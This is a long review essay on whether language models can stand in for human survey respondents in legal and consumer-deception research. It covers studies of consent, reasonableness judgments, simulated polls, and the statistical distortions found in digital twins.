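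A more direct approach is to compare base models with their post-trained versions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using records of psychological experiments on 208,021 people, measuring how much probability each model assigned to participants' actual answers. Post-trained models nearly always predicted people less well than their base models did. The average decline was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it was larger in newer models. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

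These results implicate post-training in general more than safety training in particular. Training models to process images, which has no obvious connection to consent, also made them slightly worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human habits of judgment that base models had learned. If so, a model might deny that Steve consented because that is the canonical view, which an expert would defend.

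Sommers found weak evidence of the same thing. In the experiment that included Steve, participants with more years of education saw less consent. She warns that some of the demographic differences in her studies will be due to chance, since she tested so many. Still, a model that answers like a highly educated person would probably err in this direction even without safety training.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving Steve's story to a base model and to versions of it whose further training differs only in whether it included safety examples. If ratings fell only in the versions trained on safety examples, that would support Arbel's suggestion. They could also ask law graduates to rate the story to see whether the models' low scores are close to an expert's.

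### A fee in the small print

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, asked lay people and people with legal training about another lie to a buyer. William buys a car on a five-year payment plan. The salesperson tells him that the plan has no fees and shows him a flyer with the same claim. William signs the contract without reading it, but the contract allows the dealer to charge him $2.99 for each payment. He would have refused the plan if he had known about the fee. The story comes from a 2015 Federal Trade Commission case against a car-loan company.

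Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7. The table gives their average agreement.

| Statement | Lay people | Legally trained people |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 | 4.35 |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 | 3.51 |
| It is fair to make him pay | 3.26 | 2.79 |

Lay people thought the fee unfair but expected a court to enforce it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call this attitude formalism, meaning that people treat whatever they signed as binding even if the other side lied to get the signature. The legally trained group was much less sure that a court would enforce the fee or that the buyer had consented. The two groups' fairness ratings did not differ significantly.

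The 57 lay participants came from Mechanical Turk. The 57 legally trained participants were students and alumni recruited at Harvard and Yale reunions, and 61% were still students. Arbel also describes a Harvard and Yale sample in his text, but in a footnote he says the original survey covered 56 lay people and 92 clerks in California courts. He cites the version published in 2020, so revisions might account for some of the difference. The statistical tests in the 2019 version fit two groups of 57. Arbel also reports the size of his own simulated sample inconsistently, as 127 respondents in the text and 423 participants, including 43 lawyers, in the footnote.

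### Whose answers the models gave

All eight models rated enforceability highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Arbel presents this as evidence that they had absorbed lay formalism, but he acknowledges that the legally trained group ranked the statements in the same order, so the ranking cannot show which group the models resemble. He also found that 23 of the 24 model averages fell within one standard deviation of the lay average. This cannot show which group they resemble either, because the lay answers varied so widely, with standard deviations of about 2 points, that all three legally trained averages also fell within that range.

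The levels are more informative. Arbel treated each model's three averages as a point in space and measured its distance from each human group. If e, c and f are a model's ratings for enforceability, consent and fairness, the table's figures make its distance from lay people:

√[(e − 5.65)² + (c − 4.77)² + (f − 3.26)²]

The distance from the legally trained group uses that group's averages instead. With personas, five of the eight models were closer to lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained group. A fair coin would give five or more heads in eight tosses 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that most models in general are closer to lay people.

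The distance also combines three questions. The models' average did not differ significantly from the lay average on enforceability, was about midway between the two human groups on consent, and was significantly below the lay average on fairness. The formula gives fairness the same weight as the other questions, even though the human groups barely differ on it. A model that simply rates the fee harshly can therefore end up closer to the legally trained group without answering like a lawyer.

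The best evidence that the models answer like lay people comes from the enforceability ratings, where the lay and legally trained groups were 1.30 points apart and the models were close to the lay group. But legal reasoning could lead to the same rating, since American courts often hold people to contracts they have not read. Even in the legally trained group, 51% agreed that a court would make William pay.

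Lay people gave their answers without knowing much about consumer fraud law. When Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told participants about laws against deceptive sales, their views of such contracts changed, though they did not entirely stop believing that the written terms bind. Language models' training data covers these laws. To simulate William's neighbours, a model has to answer as if its training had not covered them, and the persona prompt has to produce that effect by describing someone's age, job and schooling.

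Personas helped a little, moving the models' average about 0.3 points closer to lay people's on each question. Six of the eight models moved closer overall. The improvement was just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was in group averages. For individuals, Binz and colleagues found that giving a model a participant's age, education and similar details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's answers.

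"Lawyerly" is a rough label, because law students and judges can respond differently to the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges. The judges were influenced by whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which is legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of the portrayal, as law students had done in the same experiment. A model that answers like the mostly student group at Harvard and Yale may therefore be a poor guide to what a judge would do.

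The fee study also gives some reason to doubt the safety-training explanation. If safety training had made the models unwilling to say that any deceived buyer consents, their consent ratings should have been very low for William too. But the midpoint between the two groups' ratings is about 4.1, only 0.6 points below lay people's. After the lie about Steve's points, the models' ratings had been 2.3 points below.

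A narrower version of the explanation could still be right. William's contract expressly authorises the fee, and participants rated a statement about consent to that fee. For Steve's story, the statement was "there was consent in this situation", which sounds more like a discussion of sex or medicine and may trigger a stricter response. Researchers could check this by asking instead whether Steve consented to buying the toy.

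### What this means for rating deception

Respondents in both experiments were told about the lie, so the results concern how people judge a deception they already know about. Nobody had to notice that the flyer was false or work out what a buyer would believe after reading it. The results therefore do not show whether models can identify which advertisements mislead people.

Models seem most useful here for identifying which lies matter. They rated the importance of the points to Steve within 0.1 of the human average and correctly ranked the product second, although they exaggerated the gap. The Federal Trade Commission must also consider whether a false impression is material, so a model could help an investigator decide which of an advertiser's false claims to examine first.

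The models are less reliable at predicting how badly people think the buyer was wronged. They judged there to be less consent than people did in Steve's case and less fairness than lay people did in William's, so their answers favored the buyer more than the public's did in both. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions* reports a similar mismatch in judgments of whistleblowers. The models in that study broadly reproduced people's views of a whistleblower's character but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to the disclosure than people did.

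This matters if a regulator wants to predict what deceived customers will do. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that fine print contradicting the seller's promise made people less willing to sue, complain to the company or even post a bad review. Many believed they were bound by what they had signed. If simulated customers see the deal as less fair and less consensual than real ones do, they may also complain more readily, and a regulator relying on them could expect complaints about a fraud that real customers would not report. Arbel did not ask the models about complaints, so this is a guess.

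Another of Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's experiments would better test whether models share lay formalism. They varied whether the seller lied and found that, when the fine print allowed the charge, the lie made little difference to whether people thought the contract would or should be enforced. Arbel used only the version with the lie. If adding the lie sharply lowered the models' enforceability ratings, the close match between their ratings and lay people's in William's case would be coincidental, and deception would affect the models' ratings far more than it affects the public's.

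## Twenty-five questions about reasonable amounts

Arbel's three replications used only six stories, all about companies that skipped a precaution or sellers who lied. Reasonableness matters in many other areas of law, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) covered more of them with much simpler questions. The three Duke University researchers asked people and models for a reasonable number in twenty-five situations, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many hours a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's study of the word "reasonable", and twelve were new.

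The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online survey service. About half gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI released the twenty-six models in 2024 or 2025. Each model gave a reasonable amount for each question twenty times, with no memory of its earlier answers. This made 520 answers per question before the researchers removed unusable and extreme ones.

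Patel and colleagues gave the models no personas and told them to give a number without any reasoning. They therefore collected the models' own judgments, not the answers of simulated respondents. They also asked both people and models for "legally reasonable" amounts and told them to imagine judging for a legal purpose, which may have prompted the models to think of legal rules.

The study can show whether people's and models' answers have a similar level and spread, but not whether the same facts shift both sets of answers in the same direction, because nothing varied within a question.

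### How the answers differed

Patel and colleagues compared the answers with three statistical tests. One of these, the Brown–Forsythe test, compares the spread of people's and models' answers, measured as the average distance from each group's median. The spreads differed most for the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features. Half the models' answers lay within 2 percentage points of their median, while half the people's lay within 5 points of theirs.

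The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For each hourly fee that a charity might pay its lawyer, it compares the share of human answers at or below that fee with the share of model answers at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For lawyers' fees, the gap was 75 percentage points, because the models' answers were much higher than people's.

The Brunner–Munzel test shows which group tends to give larger numbers. If M is a randomly chosen model answer and H a randomly chosen human answer, it estimates:

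P(M > H) + ½P(M = H)

A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to answer higher. For the number of days the government can detain an immigrant in order to remove them from the country, the result was 0.94, so a model's answer nearly always exceeded a person's.

After correcting for the number of tests, Patel and colleagues found that people's and models' answers differed significantly in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, in the whole distribution on 23, and in the tendency to be higher or lower on 19. Only two questions showed no significant difference on any of the three tests. They concerned delays to a building project and how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them.

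### Whether the models "generally track" people

Despite these results, Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers "generally track" people's. With more than 200 people and about 500 model answers per question, even small differences can easily be statistically significant. Only four of the 19 significant Brunner–Munzel results were at least 0.80 or at most 0.20, and only four of the 23 significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov gaps reached 50 percentage points.

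As with Arbel's thousands of runs, the significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat each model's twenty answers as independent. That is a reason to pay more attention to the sizes of the differences, as Patel and colleagues do.

Their cut-offs make the models look somewhat better. If "extreme" meant at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, seven questions would qualify instead of four. They also point out that the models' answers mostly fall within the range of human answers, which is easy when people disagree widely. They say that no model average or median is wildly different from the human one, but that is hard to accept for immigrant detention, where the models' median was 90 days and people's was 10, with half of people's answers within 8 days of it.

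In an earlier draft, Patel and colleagues wrote that models roughly approximate the mean human response. In the published version, they make the more cautious claim that the distributions differ but often stay within the human range. It would help to know how much two groups of people would differ on the same questions, since their answers would not match exactly either.

Patel and colleagues collected the ideal amounts to see whether models lean towards the ideal when their answers differ from people's, but they do not report a test of this. There was some reason to expect such a lean. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For 24 of 36 things, the first number was on the ideal side of the average.

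That result is weaker than it looks. For 32 of the 36 things, GPT-4's first numbers averaged between 2 and 6, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day. The ideal was often zero, as with lies told in a week, so a model that answered 3 to almost everything would often seem to lean towards the ideal.

### The same answer again and again

Nearly every model answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. On this and five other questions, at least the middle half of the models' answers were identical. For example, their usual answer for the price of a permit to hold a demonstration in a park was $50. Patel and colleagues say that the models treat legal standards such as reasonable notice, which leave room for judgment, as if they were rules that fix the answer in advance, such as speed limits.

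People's answers were sometimes more uniform than the models'. Patel and colleagues report the median distance of answers from the median answer for 22 of the questions. This distance was smaller for models on 13 questions, equal on four and larger on five. On immigrant detention, it was 60 days for models and 8 for people. Some of the 20 significant differences in spread therefore come from questions on which people agreed more than models did.

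A model may repeat itself even when it has learned that people disagree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports this kind of repetition in GPT-4o, one of the models in the Duke study. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. But it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe that distribution in a single answer.

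The same gap appeared with real survey questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of personas and 100 questions from the Pew Research Center. They measured error as the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. The error was 0.46 when the model answered as one persona at a time and 0.22 when it estimated the whole distribution at once. Further training seems to make the repetition worse. In one family of models, the error on artificial distributions rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

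Twenty answers of "24 hours" show which answer a model is most likely to give, but not whether it has learned that some people would say 12 or 48. Asking each model what percentage of Americans would give each answer might capture more of the variation in people's answers. Patel and colleagues asked only for single numbers, so their results can't show whether it would.

Models from different companies give the same number, which repetition within a model does not explain. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They took the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style.

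In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. They also show that answers to the same request can score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

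The Duke study avoids both problems. It includes people's answers, and the answers are numbers, so recognizing that two models both said 24 doesn't require a similarity measure. It is therefore better evidence that models are more uniform than people, at least on questions like the landlord's notice.

### A false odometer reading

One of the twenty-five questions concerns a false odometer reading given to a used-car buyer. The odometer reads 150,000 miles, and respondents say how much difference from the actual mileage would be reasonable. Models tolerated larger discrepancies than people did, with a Brunner–Munzel result of 0.82.

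Half the people's answers were within 100 miles of their median, while the corresponding distance for models was 2,000 miles. The models' median must therefore have been at least 2,000 miles. A discrepancy can't be negative, so at least half of a group's answers lie between zero and its median, and the distance that covers half the answers can't be larger than the median itself.

In Arbel's stories, models sided with the deceived buyer more than people did, but here they were more lenient than people towards an inaccurate odometer reading. The wording may explain the difference. Arbel's respondents knew that a salesperson had lied, while the odometer question mentions no lie and does not say whether the reading is too high or too low. Someone who thinks of a dishonest seller might allow almost no error, while someone who thinks of an imperfect instrument might allow one or two per cent, which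 is 1,500 to 3,000 miles on this car.

Federal law sets no allowance in miles that the models could be repeating. Under a regulation that FindLaw reprints, sellers who know that an odometer reading is wrong by more than the odometer's calibration error must state that buyers should not rely on it. The models may have been estimating calibration error, but testing this would require a version of the question that explains why the reading was wrong. Until that is tested, it would be risky to use a model's tolerance to decide which false mileage claims buyers would object to.

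### Answers that favour governments and companies

Patel and colleagues noticed that models often gave answers more favourable to governments and companies than people did. The table shows the medians that support most of this claim. The last column gives the Brunner–Munzel result, where figures above 0.5 mean that models tended to give higher answers than people. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for the employer's competitors.

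| Question | People | Models | Brunner–Munzel result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 0.66 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 0.79 |
| Immigrant detention before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 0.29 |
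| Length of a non-compete clause (months) | 6 | 12 | 0.78 |

The models' median answer for how long police can reasonably track a suspect by GPS without a warrant was also higher than people's, at 2 compared with 1. The question asked for an answer in weeks, but the article reports these medians in days, so the units are uncertain.

Other answers point the opposite way. Models set a lower price for a demonstration permit than people did, which favours protesters over the city. They also allowed a builder lower unexpected costs and a technology company fewer data breaches. The pollution question is also ambiguous, because an answer of 30% could mean that the respondent trusts the company or that they would accept only a 30% risk.

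Patel and colleagues did not write the questions to detect a political tilt, and they do not know their respondents' politics. They note that earlier studies found chatbots leaning liberal, and that their own human sample may have been liberal enough to make the models look conservative by comparison. Models were more generous to the government on four of the five questions about state power. That pattern is fairly consistent, but five questions are very few, and the evidence about companies is even weaker.

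### Whether the models recalled legal rules

Patel and colleagues think the models' training data is unlikely to contain the answers in the way it contains the minimum age for a US senator. But for several of their most striking results, the models' answer matches a number in the law.

The clearest case is immigrant detention. A federal statute (govinfo) requires the government to remove a person within 90 days of a final removal order and to detain them during that period. The models' median answer was exactly 90 days. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001, FindLaw), the Supreme Court treated six months as a presumptively reasonable limit on detention after such an order.

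The landlord's notice also fits. The City of Oakland's *Landlord's Right to Enter & Tenant's Right to Privacy* explains that California law presumes 24 hours is reasonable unless evidence shows otherwise. The *Massachusetts Noncompetition Agreement Act* sets a general maximum of 12 months for non-compete clauses, the same as the models' median.

Some of these matches are more convincing than others. Twelve months is a natural round number, and the Massachusetts figure is a ceiling in one state. People in Tobia and colleagues' American sample also had a median of 24 hours for a landlord's notice, so a model could have learned that figure from ordinary life. Ninety days is harder to explain without the statute, because it is so far from what people said. Even so, at least half of the models' answers to that question were either 30 days or fewer or 150 days or more, so the models did not simply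 repeat the statute.

Recall also doesn't explain some other answers. According to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they install a GPS device on a vehicle and use it to monitor the vehicle's movements. A model that recalled this case would have reason to allow little or no tracking without a warrant, but the models allowed more than people did. The odometer regulation contains no mileage figure to recall, and it would be strange for a law to set the share of profits a car maker should spend on safety.

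Earlier experiments gave mixed results. GPT-4o followed precedent in Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, but the models in Arbel's negligence study gave custom more weight than the cost-benefit formula in legal textbooks. Models most likely use a legal number when they have learned one that fits and otherwise rely on a looser standard.

If so, part of the apparent tilt towards government comes from the law. A model that repeats a statute will look pro-government whenever the statute allows the government more than the public would. This does not make the model a better substitute for ordinary people, most of whom have probably never heard of the 90-day period, but it does change the remedy. Researchers could try removing the word "legally" or setting the question in an invented country. They could also ask each model separately what the law says and check whether its reply predicts the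 amount it calls reasonable.

What the judge had told the real jury would also matter when simulating it. Jurors who learned about the 90-day period might give answers much closer to the models'. The Duke participants had no such information, and their instructions discouraged them from looking anything up.

### Whose answers the models resembled

Legal scholars have long worried that the reasonable person has the outlook of some groups and not others. Patel and colleagues used cosine similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of particular groups.

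Each group's typical answers make a list of twenty-five numbers. Because the questions use different units, Patel and colleagues rescaled each one so that the lowest answer being compared became 0 and the highest became 1. If mᵢ is a model family's rescaled answer to question i, and hᵢ is a human group's, their similarity is:

Σmᵢhᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² × √Σhᵢ²)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions and lower when the models' answers are high on questions where the people's answers are low. Overall size doesn't affect it, so if every rescaled answer from a group were half the models' answer, the similarity would still be 1.

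Every model family was more similar to men than to women, to white respondents than to non-white ones, to people aged 45 or over than to younger people, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without. To check the pattern, Patel and colleagues built composite respondents by drawing an answer to each question at random from a group. They built composite models the same way, calculated the similarity between the two, and repeated the process thousands of times. The table shows the average similarities and Cohen's d, the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation.

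| Groups compared | Similarity to models | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 0.702 / 0.695 | 0.10 |
| White / non-white | 0.702 / 0.686 | 0.22 |
| 45 or over / 18 to 44 | 0.706 / 0.691 | 0.20 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher / less education | 0.706 / 0.687 | 0.25 |

These differences are small. The largest is for education. A composite respondent from the more educated group would be closer to the models than one from the less educated group about 57% of the time, and 50% would mean no difference. For sex, the figure is about 53%.

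All four differences are highly significant, but mostly because there were so many draws. The reported statistics imply about 10,000 draws per group, while only about 250 people gave reasonable amounts, and about 65 of them were non-white. Drawing repeatedly from the same 65 people cannot show how much the result would change with a different 65.

A small group's averages are also noisier, which could make the group look less similar to the models. This noise might contribute to the results for race and education, where the less similar group was the smaller one. It cannot explain the result for age, because the sample contained more people under 45 than over.

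The human groups' answers differed significantly on only three of the twenty-five questions. More educated people named higher lawyers' fees than less educated people, and men named higher interest rates and permit prices than women. On lawyers' fees, every model family was closer to the more educated group, perhaps because its members knew more about what lawyers charge. On interest rates, four of the six families were closer to men. Racial and age groups didn't differ significantly on any single question, so the results for race and age depend on adding up small differences across the whole survey.

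The questions were also poorly suited to finding larger differences between groups. Scholars expect men and women to disagree about when a mistake about sexual consent is reasonable, and Black and white people to disagree about whether a police stop was reasonable. The survey didn't ask about sexual consent, and its only question about police stops was how many minutes one should take.

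## Simulated opinion polls and the people they misrepresent

Few of the questions in the Duke study divide Americans by race, age or party, so the study was a weak test of whose views a model reproduces. Opinion polls include many questions that do, and pollsters have large samples of real answers to compare with the model's. Silicon sampling began with this kind of survey.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short backstories based on real participants in American election surveys, and its simulated votes closely matched the participants' own. By contrast, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 American demographic groups on poll questions and found a mismatch about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.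 Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch.

A year later, Bisbee et al. had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate their feelings towards social and political groups in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. The average ratings were close to the public's, but the same prompt gave different results three months later, and researchers who rent a model from a company cannot stop the company from changing it.

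*Synthetic respondents*, a set of online research notes, distinguishes two uses of the method. One is to reproduce how opinion is distributed within a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45. The other is to predict a particular person's answers from their earlier answers or demographic details, and researchers call the result a digital twin. A court that wants to know how many people a statement misleads needs only the first, though a pollster can also try to estimate that number by combining the answers of many digital twins.

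### What pollsters found

In 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared AI digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

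Pew has a stake in the question, since its reputation depends on talking to people. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Verasight has a more direct commercial interest because it sells surveys of real people, but it has published a series of detailed comparisons that include some figures favourable to simulation.

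In *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave models the demographic and political traits of 1,500 real respondents and asked for each person's answers. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real figures for President Trump's approval and congressional voting intention by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors for the main demographic groups averaged about 8 points, and the error for Black respondents reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump.

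Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later summarised the first study as showing that simulated samples come within four points on common political questions. Four points was the best result, and the errors ranged up to 23 points. Someone choosing a model for a question nobody has polled would not know which end of that range to expect.

The errors are much larger on unfamiliar questions. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS differed from a real poll by 2.1 points on approval of Trump and by 1.8 on voting intention for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. The most likely reason is that news coverage contains thousands of poll results about presidents, so a model can learn what the public thinks of Trump without being able to predict opinion on other topics. Most legal questions are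 closer to the unfamiliar kind, because pollsters don't regularly publish results on matters such as what buyers understand by a particular label.

When Verasight increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the standard error of a 50% result from 2.2 points to 0.7. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, switched to a better model, GPT-5, and added respondents' voting records and one of their political attitudes, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

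Elections give a fairer test, because the result does not yet exist when the simulation runs. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The simulation did respectably, since an error of 8.3 points in the margin is only about 4 points in each candidate's share, and with 14 races the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. But a state's past elections are a good guide to its next one, and no similar record exists for a new advertisement.

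### Errors that cancel

THESEUS had an overall error of 6.6 points, but its error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Verasight explains that the system pulled every group towards an even split. A made-up example shows how this can leave the overall result almost unchanged. Suppose the two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and everyone says whether they approve of a president.

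| Group | Real approval (%) | Simulated approval (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 10 | 24 | +14 |
| Republicans | 86 | 74 | −12 |
| Everyone | 48 | 49 | +1 |

A researcher who checked only the last row would think the simulation was excellent, because the errors have opposite signs and cancel. They would not cancel if the question were about an advertisement aimed mostly at Republicans. Under its rule, the Federal Trade Commission considers the group an advertisement targets, so accuracy for the whole public is little reassurance.

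Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while THESEUS shrank the differences between parties. These results are compatible, since the direction of the error can vary by topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They tended to erase differences in lived experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating others by education, sex and race. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. As with the effect sizes in Arbel's studies, no single correction factor would work, because the direction of the errors depends on both the topic and the model.

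Ratto also found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. To see how bad that is, let m be the share of the whole public that gives some answer, and let d be the amount by which a group differs from it. The group's real figure is m + d, so assigning it the average produces an error of size |d|. If the simulation misjudges the overall level by a and estimates the group's difference as d′, the size of its error is:

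|a + d′ − d|

When the overall level is right (a = 0), the simulation beats the average if it places the group on the correct side of the average and at less than twice its true distance from it. This is an easy test, and it would be alarming for a model to fail it often. But a model can also do worse than the average because its overall level is wrong. If a group is 4 points below the public and the model gets that difference exactly right but sets the overall level 5 points too high, its estimate for the group is off by 5 points, while the average is off by 4.

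The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the average comes from the real survey, which a researcher using simulation instead would not have. The models' failure to reproduce which groups differ most is stronger evidence that the personas themselves add wrong information. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Patel and colleagues found small differences in the same direction by education and race in judgments of legal reasonableness.

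### Flattening and the outsider's voice

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) trace such errors to how models learn. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities.

One problem is flattening, in which a model gives every member of a group much the same answer. Training favours majority views, so a view held by 60% of a group can become the view of every simulated member. Suppose 60% of older people and 40% of younger people think a bank's letter is clear. A model that always gives the majority answer will report 100% for older people and 0% for younger people. This widens the gap from 20 points to 100 and makes each group look unanimous. Flattening could therefore explain both the exaggerated differences and the nearly universal answers that Pew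 found.

It cannot explain a pull towards an even split. A model would produce that pattern if it largely ignored the persona, or if it hedged because it could not predict the person's opinion.

A model may also answer the way outsiders imagine members of a group would. Writers seldom state their own race, sex or disability when they discuss something else. Text that does mention a group often comes from people outside it, and a model trained on such text will associate the group's name with what outsiders write about it. For example, a researcher might ask a simulated deaf customer whether a phone company's price list is confusing. The simulated customer might talk about captions and accessibility, while most real deaf customers would be trying to work out the price.

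Outsiders' assumptions could distort a judgment about deception in either direction. The Federal Trade Commission thinks terminally ill people may be especially open to exaggerated hope. A simulated cancer patient could reproduce that assumption even if years of disappointing treatments had made many real patients hard to fool. The simulated response would then look like independent evidence for the assumption it repeated.

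Wang and colleagues could reduce these problems but not remove them. One method was to give the persona a name common in the group instead of stating the group. That may help with race or sex, but a name doesn't indicate whether someone is terminally ill.

Simulated polls can also miss rare answers among the public as a whole. In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it put to 2,000 American adults and to a model imitating them. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies answer options that people chose but the model systematically failed to select. A simulated poll could likewise miss a minority of people who misunderstand an advertisement.

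### Digital twins of particular people

A model given a persona with six or seven traits has to guess the rest, so one natural remedy is to describe the person in more detail. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this with "twins", simulated versions of real people based on each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 studies on the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They also tested empty personas and personas with only demographic details.

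On average, people's answers had a correlation of about 0.20 with their twins' answers, so a straight-line prediction from the twin's answer would typically account for about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without any personal information.

The researchers group the errors into five distortions:

- **Stereotyping:** a twin's answers depend too heavily on the groups the person belongs to.
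- **Insufficient individuation:** twins differ from one another less than people do.
- **Representation bias:** twins are more accurate for some people than for others, and do better with educated, well-paid and politically moderate people.
- **Ideological bias:** twins' answers have a political slant that their human counterparts' lack.
- **Hyper-rationality:** twins reason more like an ideal decision-maker than people do.

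Smaller studies also found that simulations represent individuals poorly. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis, compared 600 people in the United States and Egypt with 18 simulated datasets. The simulations reproduced the broad pattern of what people approved of, but had mixed success with single questions and matched individual people poorly. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports another study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they represented.

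A court needs to know how many people believe a claim, not whether a particular person does, so errors about individuals would matter little if they averaged out. But they do not average out when the simulated twins differ too little from one another and lean in the same political and rational direction. Extra detail about each person also did not substantially improve estimates of the population's average answer.

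### Respondents who know too much

Of the five distortions, hyper-rationality is the most troublesome for research on deception, and excess knowledge is a closely related problem. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai found an early example when they asked simulated people for obscure facts, such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's guesses vary widely, but several of the newer models gave the exact figure for nearly everyone they simulated. The researchers called this hyper-accuracy distortion.

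Morris's poll shows a milder sign of the same problem. About 3% of the real respondents answered "don't know", but even the best model almost never did.

People are often misled because they lack some piece of knowledge. Consider a bottle of sunflower oil with a label announcing that it contains no cholesterol. The statement is true, but it is true of practically every vegetable oil, and a shopper who doesn't know that may think this brand is healthier than the one beside it. Let k be the share of shoppers who know the fact, and let q be the share of the remaining shoppers who draw the false conclusion. If nobody who knows the fact is misled, the share misled is:

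(1 − k)q

If 30% of real shoppers know the fact and 40% of the others are misled, the label misleads 28% of shoppers. If 90% of simulated shoppers know the fact and everything else is the same, the label misleads only 4% of them. A simulation can therefore interpret the label correctly and still make a serious problem look negligible, just because it overstates how many shoppers know the fact.

The same difficulty affects experiments on misinformation. One study in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* concerned accuracy nudges, which are short reminders to think about whether news is true before sharing it. A nudge can help only people who would otherwise share something false. If a twin recognises a false headline and declines to share it without a reminder, the nudge can't improve its behaviour, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that nudges don't work. If a twin treats the reminder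 as an instruction, the researcher could wrongly conclude that they do.

A persona prompt could state that the shopper does not know about vegetable oils. But the researcher would then have to decide how many shoppers to describe this way, which largely determines the result, and getting that number right would require asking real people. A short factual quiz would be cheaper than a full survey of how people understand the label, and it would show whether the simulated shoppers' k was close to right. It would not show whether q was right, since a model told to be ignorant may exaggerate the ignorance.

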